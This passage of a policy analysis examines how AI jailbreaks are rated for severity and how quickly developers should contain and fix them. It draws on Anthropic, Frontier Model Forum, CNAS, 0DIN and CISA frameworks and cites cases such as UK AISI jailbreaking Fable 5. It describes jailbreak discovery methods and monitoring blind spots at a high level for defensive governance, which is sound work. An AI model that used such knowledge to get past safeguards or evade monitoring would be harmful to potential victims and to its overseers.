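The public trick could sometimes be the greater danger, because a small gain for thousands of people may do more harm than a large gain for one team. But adding up the scores assumes that a point on one axis is worth as much as a point on another. On an exponential scale where each point tripled the risk, the public trick's six-point lead would make it 3⁶ = 729 times as serious, which is hard to believe. Under its rules, Anthropic could choose to raise the other jailbreak's rating but could not lower the public trick's.

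### The Jailbreak Rating Framework and CNAS's axes

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. The article calls Anthropic's draft framework "strikingly similar" but reports no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. A connection seems likely because Anthropic said in June that it was drafting a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

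A rater using the Forum's framework gives a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four measures. Capability gain and capability scope describe its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely attackers are to use it. The combined rating runs from low to critical. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to help organisations find the most serious vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first.

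In June, CNAS proposed a different set of axes for a US government process. It describes levels on each axis but assigns no points, and it recommends a faster and stronger response to more severe jailbreaks.

| What the rater assesses | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
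| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length of the task it survives | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| Harms covered | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Any domain |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | No numerical score |

The Forum's measure of how easy a jailbreak is to find seems better than Anthropic's. A jailbreak scores 0 if finding it takes a great deal of paid model use, special access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Raters would still have to be careful about scoring a jailbreak 0 just because its finder had special access. When UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw more of the model's safeguards than customers do, but an ordinary customer might still have found the same jailbreaks more slowly.

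The Forum also gives capability gain more weight. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should stop a trivial jailbreak from getting a high rating just because it is public and easy to use.

The two ends of the Forum's capability scale may conflict, however. A score of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, while a 3 means the jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards. If a small model has no skills that attackers lack, a perfect jailbreak of it would fit both descriptions. It should score 0, since the attacker has gained nothing, and the final version of the scale should make this clear.

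To use the top of the scale, a rater has to know what the model can do without its safeguards and whether the jailbreak makes its answers worse. The two older jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 made its answers worse, but OpenAI's strongest jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol did not. A rater who checked only whether the model still refused would miss this difference.

Software security has dealt with similar problems for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three existing systems. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to choose an action instead of producing a single score.

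Security teams use EPSS alongside CVSS because attackers never exploit many of the flaws that look severe. Both jailbreak scales combine severity and likelihood in one rating, so a developer should publish the four scores next to the total. Readers can then distinguish a severe jailbreak that is hard to find from a mild one that is widely available.

### When the baseline moves

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. Tom's Hardware gives the example of jailbreaking a model to flood a website with traffic, a service that attackers can already buy on the black market. Blocking this jailbreak would protect few websites. The jailbreak would score higher if the model could carry out a better attack than the ones on sale.

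Another company's carelessness can also raise the baseline. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed that breaking some rival models' safeguards cost less than $300. If raters count what those models can do after a jailbreak, each poorly protected model lowers the severity rating of similar jailbreaks in other models. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid this kind of race to the bottom.

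The 2023 policy classified whole models, while the new scale sorts individual flaws. But a developer could easily cite a CJS-0 rating as evidence that its model is safe. Raters can prevent this by giving two scores for capability gain, one measured against everything available today and the other against tools other than AI models. If the first is 0 and the second is high, the jailbreak may not be urgent for the developer, but the industry as a whole has a problem.

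The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, an older scale from the AI security organisation 0DIN, treats other companies' models in the opposite way, giving a technique a higher score if it works on more of them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers with 80% of the content the graders look for. The formula weights the share of vendors at 25%, the share of models at 15%, and the other two measures at 30% each, so this technique scores about 6.95 out of 10.

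Anthropic's scale could give a jailbreak a lower rating if other models provide the same help. Both approaches are reasonable, because fixing one model would achieve little if a technique works on five companies' models, but the technique would still need a coordinated response. However, 0DIN's formula doesn't account for uplift, so a technique can score highly for extracting forbidden text that is widely available in libraries.

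Discoverability tends to move in the opposite direction from capability gain. In February 2026, UK AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that improves an attack using only the system's visible responses. CNAS argues that it made jailbreaks much easier to find. A technique that took months of specialist work in 2025 might therefore take far less now, in which case its 2025 rating would be too low. Every rating needs a date and a list of the tools and models the rater used for comparison. The developer should repeat the rating when someone publishes the technique, a new attack method appears, or the developer changes the safeguards.

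### Who does the rating

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has a conflict of interest, because a high rating may bring bad publicity, expensive work or a government order. Anthropic's rule against lowering the total reduces the room for bias, but the company still chooses the four scores that go into the total, and a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. The choice of comparison models matters most, since adding one stronger model to the list can turn a gain into a zero.

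CNAS recommends that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, and assess the risk. This would have helped in June, when Anthropic complained that the evidence was verbal and officials relied on a partner's credibility. It would not remove every conflict, because a government can be on bad terms with a company. It would also be slower than an internal rating unless the agencies had enough staff.

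Anthropic has agreed to part of this. It promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. Under these commitments, the company still decides which jailbreaks are significant.

In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue that researchers who find jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable way to report them to companies. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect reports of potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A report should include the exact prompts, the model version, the access route, the number of attempts and the full answers, since a rater can't score capability gain from a summary.

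As a workable compromise, the reporter and the developer can each score a jailbreak before seeing the other's results. If their ratings differ, the developer acts on the higher one while an independent tester compares the four scores to see what needs to be measured. The process adds little work when the ratings agree.

### Harms other than cyberattacks

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks, although Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology and chemistry. Raters could reuse their general structure for those fields, but some definitions would have to change.

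In cybersecurity, Anthropic gives its top capability score to help that is useful to experts. In biology, developers also worry a great deal about help that lets a person with basic training do what previously took an expert. A jailbreak that reliably helped novices through a difficult laboratory procedure might give experts nothing new, so a rater who followed the cyber definition closely would score it too low. Rating by breadth could also mislead, because a jailbreak that works only on the step where most weapons projects fail could be more useful than a broad one.

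The Log4Shell example also transfers badly to biology. Software defenders can install a patch once a flaw is public, and scanners help them find the systems that need it, but nobody can patch the human body after a dangerous protocol appears online. A new jailbreak adds less when the protocol is already widely available, but the danger can stay high. A biology scale should therefore record the absolute harm as well as the gain over existing sources.

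0DIN's framework covers more kinds of harm. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each module scores how much prohibited content the model produces, from 0 to 100. A common format makes reports easier to sort, but an 80 for copyrighted text doesn't call for the same response as an 80 for a chemical weapon. Until there is a tested scale for biology, developers should have subject experts rate each biological jailbreak and write down their reasons.

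### One rating for each access route

Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak can be a nuisance in a basic chatbot, where the immediate result is a harmful answer, but a serious threat in an agent connected to a company's databases and software, which might act on the prompt.

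CNAS's depth axis captures part of this. It runs from a single exchange, through a conversation over several turns, to a long task that an agent carries out. A rater using CNAS's axes would have raised the depth rating when UK AISI extended its jailbreak of Fable 5 from single questions to tool use over several steps. Anthropic's scale and the Forum's framework don't record this change separately, though it could affect the scores for breadth and ease of use.

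The seriousness of a jailbreak depends not only on its depth but also on whether the developer can monitor use and which safeguards have been removed. A technique that takes hundreds of attempts is riskier when the customer has zero data retention, because the developer can't look for the repeated attempts afterwards. On Mythos 5, a jailbreak of the cyber classifiers gives vetted users nothing new, because they already have the model without those classifiers. On a fine-tuning service, a prompt that gets past a classifier may become far more useful once the customer has trained away the model's refusals.

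The developer should test a reported jailbreak on every route in its inventory and rate each route separately. The highest rating should determine how urgently the developer responds, and the ratings together show where a temporary restriction would help. If a jailbreak is critical only for agents that can run code, for example, the developer can suspend code execution while it works on a fix and leave the chat app open. Any route the developer hasn't tested yet should carry the highest rating found so far, because an attacker who learns of the jailbreak will try it there too.

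## Setting a maximum response time for jailbreaks

A severity rating helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not how soon to fix it. The developer also needs a maximum response time, which should depend on how fast an attacker could do serious harm with the jailbroken model. A week may be quick enough to interrupt a biological weapons project but far too slow to interrupt a cyberattack.

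### Anthropic's 50% clause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes "maximum jailbreak response times" among the safeguards for ASL-3 models. When informed of a new vulnerability that enables catastrophic harm, such as a jailbreak or a failure to detect misuse, the company would promptly "mitigate or patch" it. The policy's example of "promptly" is within "50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur". Anthropic also promised a publicly available channel for reporting such flaws privately.

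The clause sensibly ties the company's response time to how quickly an attacker could cause a catastrophe. If an attacker needs at least 30 days, the company gets 15 days to respond, and a faster threat automatically gets a shorter limit. The clock starts when someone reports the jailbreak, so time the company spends arguing about how serious it is counts against the limit.

The main weakness is that the 15-day limit starts only when Anthropic is "informed", and an attacker may have had the jailbreak for weeks by then. Suppose the attacker starts on day 0 and needs 30 days. If a researcher reports the same jailbreak on day 5, the deadline is day 20, which is in time. If the report arrives on day 20, the deadline is day 35, five days after the attacker could have finished. Anthropic would keep its promise by meeting either deadline, but the clause is sure to stop this attacker only if the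 company hears about the jailbreak within the first 15 days.

The wording leaves other gaps. The 50% is only an example, so a company that took 80% of the time could still claim to have acted promptly. "Mitigate" could mean blocking the technique completely or just making it less reliable. The time in which harm could "realistically" occur might refer to the fastest plausible attacker or a typical one. It might also cover the whole project or only the part that needs the model, which differ greatly if the attacker questions the model for a week and then works in a laboratory for months.

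### What replaced the clause

Like the clause on deployed modalities, the 50% clause never applied to a release. In the October 2024 policy, Anthropic instead required itself to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause catastrophe. It called this "rapid remediation", and its examples were fast patching, referral to law enforcement and keeping logs. Anthropic kept this wording in version 2.2 (May 2025).

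The new requirement fixed the problem with the clock, since a company that has to identify jailbreaks promptly can't wait for someone to report them. But it also removed the only number, which would have let an outsider check whether Anthropic took longer than half of a stated period. "Promptly enough" leaves most of the judgement to the company. The 2024 policy partly made up for this by requiring Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk. Anthropic also committed to exercises for incidents such as severe jailbreaks, including cases where it would have to restrict access.

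Version 3.4, effective July 2026, contains neither the rapid-remediation requirement nor a response time. In its advice on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict the model's behaviour, act quickly on violations of their usage policies, or both. It also recommends that they make a strong case that attackers could not "reliably, sustainably circumvent" these measures with jailbreaks. "Sustainably" is the closest this passage comes to a time limit. A jailbreak that the developer blocks within a day is clearly not sustainable, but the policy doesn't specify whether one that lasts a week would be.

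In June 2026, after the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic made a separate promise about cyber jailbreaks. For the most severe class, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". It is also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This promise is more concrete than the policy, but it sets no deadline for confirming the severity or completing the response, so Anthropic could take four days to confirm the severity without breaking it. Anthropic's example of a jailbreak in this class is one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, by which time a quick response can only limit the harm.

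| Anthropic's promise | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023: mitigate or patch | Anthropic learns of the flaw | "Promptly", with 50% of the time to catastrophe as an example |
| October 2024 and May 2025: identify and remediate | Not stated, but includes the time to find the flaw | Fast enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk |
| June 2026: begin mitigating the most severe cyber jailbreaks | Anthropic confirms the severity | Immediate start, no limit for finishing |
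| July 2026: version 3.4 of the policy | No specific promise | None |

Anthropic proposed to use its severity scale to calibrate its response to jailbreaks, but the text of the draft gives no response time in hours for any level. Because the scale lets Anthropic raise the rating of a jailbreak that has no quick fix, the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix could get the shortest deadlines. Such deadlines make sense only if the developer can meet them by restricting access while it works on the fix.

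Anthropic could reinstate a maximum response time without rewriting its policy, because it has committed to follow the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy departures from them. If a Risk Report set a limit of, for example, 24 hours for responding to critical cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic would have to disclose a serious failure to meet it.

### What other developers promise

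OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but none of the 2025 versions sets a deadline in hours or days for fixing a jailbreak. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest. It describes monitoring that catches malicious users within an acceptable time, before they do harm on an unacceptable scale, but doesn't define "acceptable". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists detecting and patching jailbreaks among its possible safeguards. Meta's framework deals mainly with whether to develop or release a model, and xAI's caps the share of restricted requests its models may answer.

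Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should check the current versions and ask each company whether it has an internal limit. A company without a published limit may still respond quickly. But if it has no internal limit either, its staff have to decide during an incident how long a response can take, while they are under pressure to keep the product running.

### Deriving a limit from the harm

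The assessor needs an estimate of T, the shortest time for which an attacker would need the jailbroken model to cause the harm. The developer uses up part of this time before it knows about the attack. Let d be the time from the attacker's first use of the jailbreak until the developer learns of it, r the time for triage (deciding how serious it is), and f the time to build, test and deploy a fix. The three together should take no more than a chosen fraction α of T:

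d + r + f ≤ αT.

The developer controls r and f after it learns of the jailbreak, so the limit it can promise from that moment is

r + f ≤ αT − d.

The 2023 clause is the special case in which α is 0.5 and d is zero, so it gives the right answer if the developer discovers every jailbreak as soon as an attacker starts using it.

The assessor should set T using tests of the model without safeguards. In these tests, experts can work through a project with the helpful-only version and record which steps they could not have done without it. The assessor should base T on the fastest credible attacker rather than the average one, and count only the time during which the attacker needs the model. If someone could collect every useful answer in one afternoon, T is one afternoon, even if building the weapon then takes a year.

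However, attackers can't collect all their answers early. Someone whose experiment fails has to describe the failure before the model can help, and the failure may not happen until the third week. Experts can identify which questions depend on the results of earlier work. If few do, an attacker can shorten T by asking the others at once, perhaps through several accounts.

The fraction α allows for error in the estimate T. With α at 0.5, the fix still arrives in time if the attacker is up to twice as fast as the assessor estimated. A smaller α makes sense when T is very uncertain. It also makes sense when the most useful help comes early in the project, because a fix does not remove answers the attacker already has.

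For d, the assessor can use detection times from monitoring exercises like the one for the fine-tuning service. The average detection time would be too optimistic, since half the attackers might take longer to catch. It would be safer to use the time within which the team caught 95% of the test projects.

If d is as large as αT, no promise to fix jailbreaks quickly will be enough. The developer has to detect misuse sooner, slow attackers down (for example by limiting each account's usage), or keep the route closed.

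### Two illustrative cases

The numbers in both cases are invented. In the first, a small group needs a jailbroken model's help for at least 30 days to develop a biological weapon. With α at 0.5, the developer must have a working fix in place by day 15. The table compares this with the 2023 clause, which would allow 15 days after the company learned of the jailbreak.

| Developer learns of the jailbreak | Time left under the derived limit | Latest fix under the 2023 clause |
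|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 12 days | Day 18 |
| Day 7 | 8 days | Day 22 |
| Day 12 | 3 days | Day 27 |
| Day 16 | None | Day 31, after the project could be complete |

If exercises show that the monitoring team nearly always notices such a project within 7 days, the developer can promise a fix within 8 days of learning about a jailbreak. It might spend one day on triage, five on training and testing a new classifier, and two on deploying it everywhere. That seems achievable for a company with staff ready to do the work. If detection takes 12 days, the developer has only 3 days for the same work, and speeding up detection would help more than speeding up engineering.

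Logs also have to be kept long enough. A 30-day retention period barely covers a project of this length. If someone reports the jailbreak on day 40, the records of the first ten days may be gone, and those records might show what the group was trying to make.

In the second case, a criminal group uses an agent to break into a company's network and needs the jailbroken model for 48 hours. The developer has 24 hours in total. If an automated monitor flags the jailbreak after 4 hours, 20 hours remain. If the first sign is an outside researcher's email at hour 20, only 4 hours remain, and they are lost if the email sits unread overnight. Having staff watch the reports around the clock is therefore very important for cyberattacks.

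Few developers could count on training a new classifier, testing it and deploying it everywhere in 20 hours. Simpler measures are possible in that time, such as suspending the accounts involved, turning off code execution, or sending suspicious requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed similar stopgaps for a model whose full safeguards were not ready: blocking answers, switching to a less capable model in one field, and making the monitoring more sensitive.

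A developer should therefore set two time limits, one for containment and one for repair. Containment means that the jailbreak no longer gives attackers useful help, even if honest customers temporarily lose a feature. Repair means restoring the feature without letting the jailbreak work again. In the cyber case, containment has to meet the 20-hour limit, and repair can take a week if containment holds. A stopgap that leaves the jailbreak working half the time meets neither limit, even if the developer calls it a "preliminary mitigation".

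The published limit should protect against the first attacker, but a developer that misses it still has good reason to hurry, since other attackers may start later. Suppose five groups begin 48-hour attacks one day apart, and containment takes effect 72 hours after the first group starts. The first two groups will have finished, but the developer can still interrupt the third and stop the last two from starting.

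The estimates behind these limits will change as attack methods improve. CNAS (2026) recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A developer could use these meetings to revise T and d, though they would be much too infrequent for responding to a particular jailbreak.

### CISA's three-day rule

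Software security has a longer history of deadlines for fixes. On June 10, 2026, the US cyber defence agency CISA (a different body from CAISI) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in their systems within three days. One reason it gave was that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and attempts to exploit the flaw (CISA, 2026). Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network.

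The deadline for each flaw depends on four factors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy: whether people outside the agency can reach the vulnerable system, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether the exploit gives the attacker total or only partial control. The 16 combinations of answers lead to five kinds of deadline, and Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives examples.

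| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | Attackers already exploit the flaw, and it gives total control |
| 3 days | Not known to be exploited, but reachable from outside, automatable and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers already exploit |
| 60 days | Not reachable from outside, automatable, gives partial control |
| Next major upgrade | All four answers are favourable |

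Accounts of the rule differ slightly. Federal News Network reports that a flaw must meet at least three of the four criteria to get the three-day deadline. Tenable, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, writes that known exploitation and total control are enough on their own. An agency should rely on the table in the directive itself.

Developers could adapt the four questions to jailbreaks by asking whether the affected route is open to the public, whether anyone is already using the jailbreak, whether it works without skilled prompting, and whether it unlocks a whole class of harmful help or only part of one. These questions overlap with the axes of the severity scales, but staff could probably answer them within an hour or two. They could then use the answers to set a provisional deadline while experts work out the full rating.

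The directive also gives an agency more time to patch a vulnerable system if it disconnects the system from the internet, and shortens the deadline if attackers start exploiting the flaw. The same rule would work well for jailbreaks, because a developer that quickly suspended a dangerous feature would gain time to repair it properly. Agencies can meet the three-day limit by fixing the vulnerable product, disabling it or taking it off the internet, CNA reports.

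CISA's guidance also sets an order for the work. When a new catalogue entry may need the fastest response, agencies should work out within 2 hours whether it does and which systems might be affected. Within 24 hours, they should collect any evidence that would otherwise be lost and then apply critical patches. They should analyse the evidence during the second day and report by the end of the third. A developer responding to a jailbreak should likewise save the relevant logs before changing a classifier, since a sudden block may warn the attacker to abandon the account.

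Sorting flaws this way keeps the number of urgent ones small. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of the flaws needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. A developer that gave every jailbreak the shortest deadline would soon miss some deadlines, and its staff might stop taking them seriously.

### Where the comparison fails

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Federal News Network that CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours partly because it thought agencies could manage it. Even three days may be too short. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline. Tenable cites an industry report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to resolve vulnerabilities fully in 2025, and fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue.

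An AI developer should set its limit differently from federal agencies, basing it on the danger rather than on how fast it can currently respond. Agencies have to keep most of their systems running, so a deadline they can't meet may achieve little, but a developer can decide not to open a route. If the danger requires containment within 20 hours and the developer needs three days, it should improve its response or keep the route closed rather than publish a three-day limit.

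The developer of a hosted model can change a classifier on its own servers and protect everyone on that route at once. A software company, by contrast, usually has to wait for each customer to install a patch, and CISA's deadlines are largely meant to make agencies do that. A limit borrowed from software patching could therefore be longer than necessary for a hosted model.

In other ways, jailbreaks are harder to fix than software flaws. A software patch often exists by the time an agency's deadline starts, whereas a developer may have to invent a fix for a jailbreak after the report arrives. A patch also usually removes a particular error in the code, but a classifier trained on one jailbreak may miss the next variation, as UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. The developer therefore needs to test the fix against variations before counting the jailbreak as fixed. A rushed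 fix can also block harmless requests, a problem many software patches don't have.

Jailbreaks also differ in who is at risk. An agency can protect itself by disconnecting its server, but the victims of a jailbreak may be a hospital or a city that has never used the model and has nothing to disconnect. If the jailbreak has already produced a working exploit or a laboratory protocol, the attacker still has it after the fix. The developer may then need to warn likely victims or the authorities, which a limit on repair time does not cover.

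Existing software rules are unlikely to fill the gap. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US government use, will require providers to adopt rules in line with CISA's directive by December 7, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). But CISA's catalogue identifies flaws by their numbers in a public register of software vulnerabilities, and jailbreaks usually have no such number. A cloud company could therefore meet all its patching deadlines while a jailbreak of a model it hosts still worked.

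### Legal deadlines for reporting

Laws on frontier AI also set deadlines, but these are for reporting incidents to the authorities, not for fixing their causes. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary Code of Practice adds specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

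| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
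| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These rules mostly concern harm that has already happened or serious breaches of security. A researcher's report of a new jailbreak will usually trigger none of them, even if the jailbreak is critical. A developer could comply with every reporting deadline and still leave the jailbreak open for months. A developer with 15 days to report the two-day cyberattack above could notify California almost two weeks after it ended.

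An assessor should record the two kinds of deadline separately and make sure different people are responsible for them, so that engineers don't have to wait for lawyers to finish a report. Anthropic, for example, covers the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy alone doesn't show all the company's deadlines. Its June 2026 promise to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks goes further than these laws because it applies even if no harm has occurred, but the company promised only to do so "quickly".

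### What the developer can promise on each route

In the chat app and the API, the developer can often tighten a classifier's threshold or block a known pattern within hours. Training a new classifier takes longer. The one Anthropic built in response to Amazon's report on Fable 5 was ready 18 days after the government's order, although the model was offline throughout and the company was also negotiating with officials. For these routes, a developer can reasonably promise to contain a jailbreak within hours and fix it within days.

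When a model is offered on several cloud platforms, the response time should be measured until the last platform has the fix, since attackers can move to whichever one is slowest. Anthropic's 2023 policy required contracts binding its distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures. Such contracts should include the maximum response time and name the person at each partner who can deploy an urgent change at night.

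Zero data retention affects detection more than repair. A new classifier protects customers with zero data retention as quickly as anyone else, but d is likely to be larger for them, which leaves less time for the fix. If a developer can't respond faster for these customers, it may have to limit what they can do with the model.

Updating a classifier does not prevent misuse through the accounts of vetted users who have the model without it. The main risk with these accounts is theft or a dishonest employee. The developer should promise to suspend an organisation's access within a stated time, and it needs a contact at the organisation who can quickly confirm whether suspicious work is legitimate.

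A fine-tuning service is slower to repair when the weakness is in the customers' models. If the classifiers cover those models, the developer can update the classifiers for all of them at once. But if a new training attack has got past the safety test, the developer has to retest every model that might contain it. Suppose there are 2,000 tuned models, each test takes half an hour, and the developer can run ten at a time. Retesting them all would take

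2,000 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 100 hours.

That fits within the 8 days of the biological case but not the 20 hours of the cyber case, where the developer would have to suspend the tuned models first and restore each one as it passes. Customers should know this before they build a product on the service, because a hospital or a bank may need a backup model.

For released weights, the developer can't promise any response time, because it can't patch the copies people already have. In the formula, f has no upper limit, so no value of T is long enough. On the day of release, the model therefore has to be safe enough without its safeguards.

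## Measuring whether the response time is met

A developer that promises to contain a jailbreak within 20 hours needs records of how long containment took. "We responded within a day" could refer to an automatic reply, a stopgap or a tested fix, so the records have to show when each of these happened.

### Six time stamps

| Time stamp | Event | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| First works | The technique would have succeeded on this route | Replay it against earlier versions of the model and classifiers |
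| First misused | Someone used it to seek real harm | Search the stored traffic |
| Reported | A report, or an alert from the developer's own monitors, arrived | Automatic log of the inbox or monitor |
| Confirmed | Staff reproduced the jailbreak and rated it | Dated entry by the rater |
| First mitigation | The first countermeasure took effect | Deployment log and a test of the countermeasure |
| Fix verified on every route | The last route passed its tests | Dated test result for each route |

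These time stamps give the quantities in the formula for the maximum response time. Detection time d runs from the first misuse to the report, triage time r from the report to confirmation, and fix time f from confirmation to verification. If the first mitigation only makes the jailbreak less reliable, it gets a time stamp but does not count as containment.

The "reported" timestamp should record when the message arrived, even if nobody opened it for several days. Otherwise a developer could shorten its measured response time by opening messages later.

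The developer can usually determine the first two timestamps only in retrospect, and often only as a range. If it keeps logs for 30 days and finds no misuse, the correct entry is "none found in the last 30 days". For customers with zero data retention, the correct entry is "unknown".

### The public dates of the Fable 5 case

For the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the dates Anthropic published give at least five possible response times, depending on which events count as the start and end.

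| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Government order, June 12 | Suspension of the model | Apparently the same day |
| Public release, June 9 | Government order, June 12 | 3 days |
| Government order, June 12 | End of the export controls, June 30 | 18 days |
| Government order, June 12 | Return of the model, July 1 | 19 days |
| Public release, June 9 | Return of the model, July 1 | 22 days |

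Anthropic's account lacks most of the timestamps needed to calculate the response time to the jailbreak. It gives no date for Amazon's discovery of the technique, the arrival of Amazon's report, Anthropic's own confirmation, or the new classifier's first use. It also doesn't mention whether anyone misused the technique, and it gives no separate dates for the model's return on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic cut off access on the day of the order, and a critic could say that the problem took 22 days to resolve, but neither figure is the response time to the jailbreak.

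If Amazon's researchers found the technique after the public release, at most about three days passed between discovery and suspension. But Amazon also distributes the model and might have had it before the release, so the interval could have been longer.

Research on software flaws has the same difficulty with end points. *P2Patch* (2026) measured how long gaps in official security fixes survived, counting from one change in the source code to the next. One gap in the antisamy library lasted only 13 days by this measure, yet two releases went out with it. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it stopped timing its response when engineers finished a new classifier, before customers' requests were passing through it.

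### The channels that start the clock

A response time counted from when a jailbreak is reported can be measured only if people have a way to report it. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings against criteria the researchers cannot see.

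Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. The round-the-clock monitoring team it promised in June 2026 should shorten the wait before triage starts on a new report.

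No vulnerability-reporting programme at Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) or Meta covers jailbreaks. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons but found no way to describe a jailbreak technique and got no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI directs researchers to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

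That reply is enough to set the "reported" timestamp, since it shows that the message arrived. If the company started counting only when an employee confirmed the jailbreak, the case might never enter its statistics. A developer with no reporting channel can likewise show no missed deadlines, because no reports enter its statistics. An assessor should therefore ask how many reports a developer receives and how it handles those it rejects, and should send a test report through each channel as an outsider would.

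Researchers' records could provide an independent check on the developer's dates, but non-disclosure agreements often prevent researchers from sharing them. Anthropic's agreement for the weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that protect prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. These descriptions should include the dates.

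They also want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports and notify every affected company at once. It would keep its own copy of the "reported" stamp, so a company could not later dispute when it had learned of the flaw. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released an early version of the necessary software, called FLARE-AI. It passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to take part.

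### Adapting a classifier from one example

How quickly a developer can respond to a report depends partly on how many examples of the attack it needs. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark for this in *Rapid Response*. They showed a defence between one and a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind, on variants it had not seen, and on harmless requests from real users. To test it on a variant, for instance, they might show it harmful requests written in one code and then give it requests written in another.

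All five defences in the study used what the researchers call jailbreak proliferation. A language model generates jailbreaks similar to the observed one but aimed at other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. For the best defence, the researchers trained a classifier on these examples and harmless requests, then used it to screen each prompt before it reached the main model.

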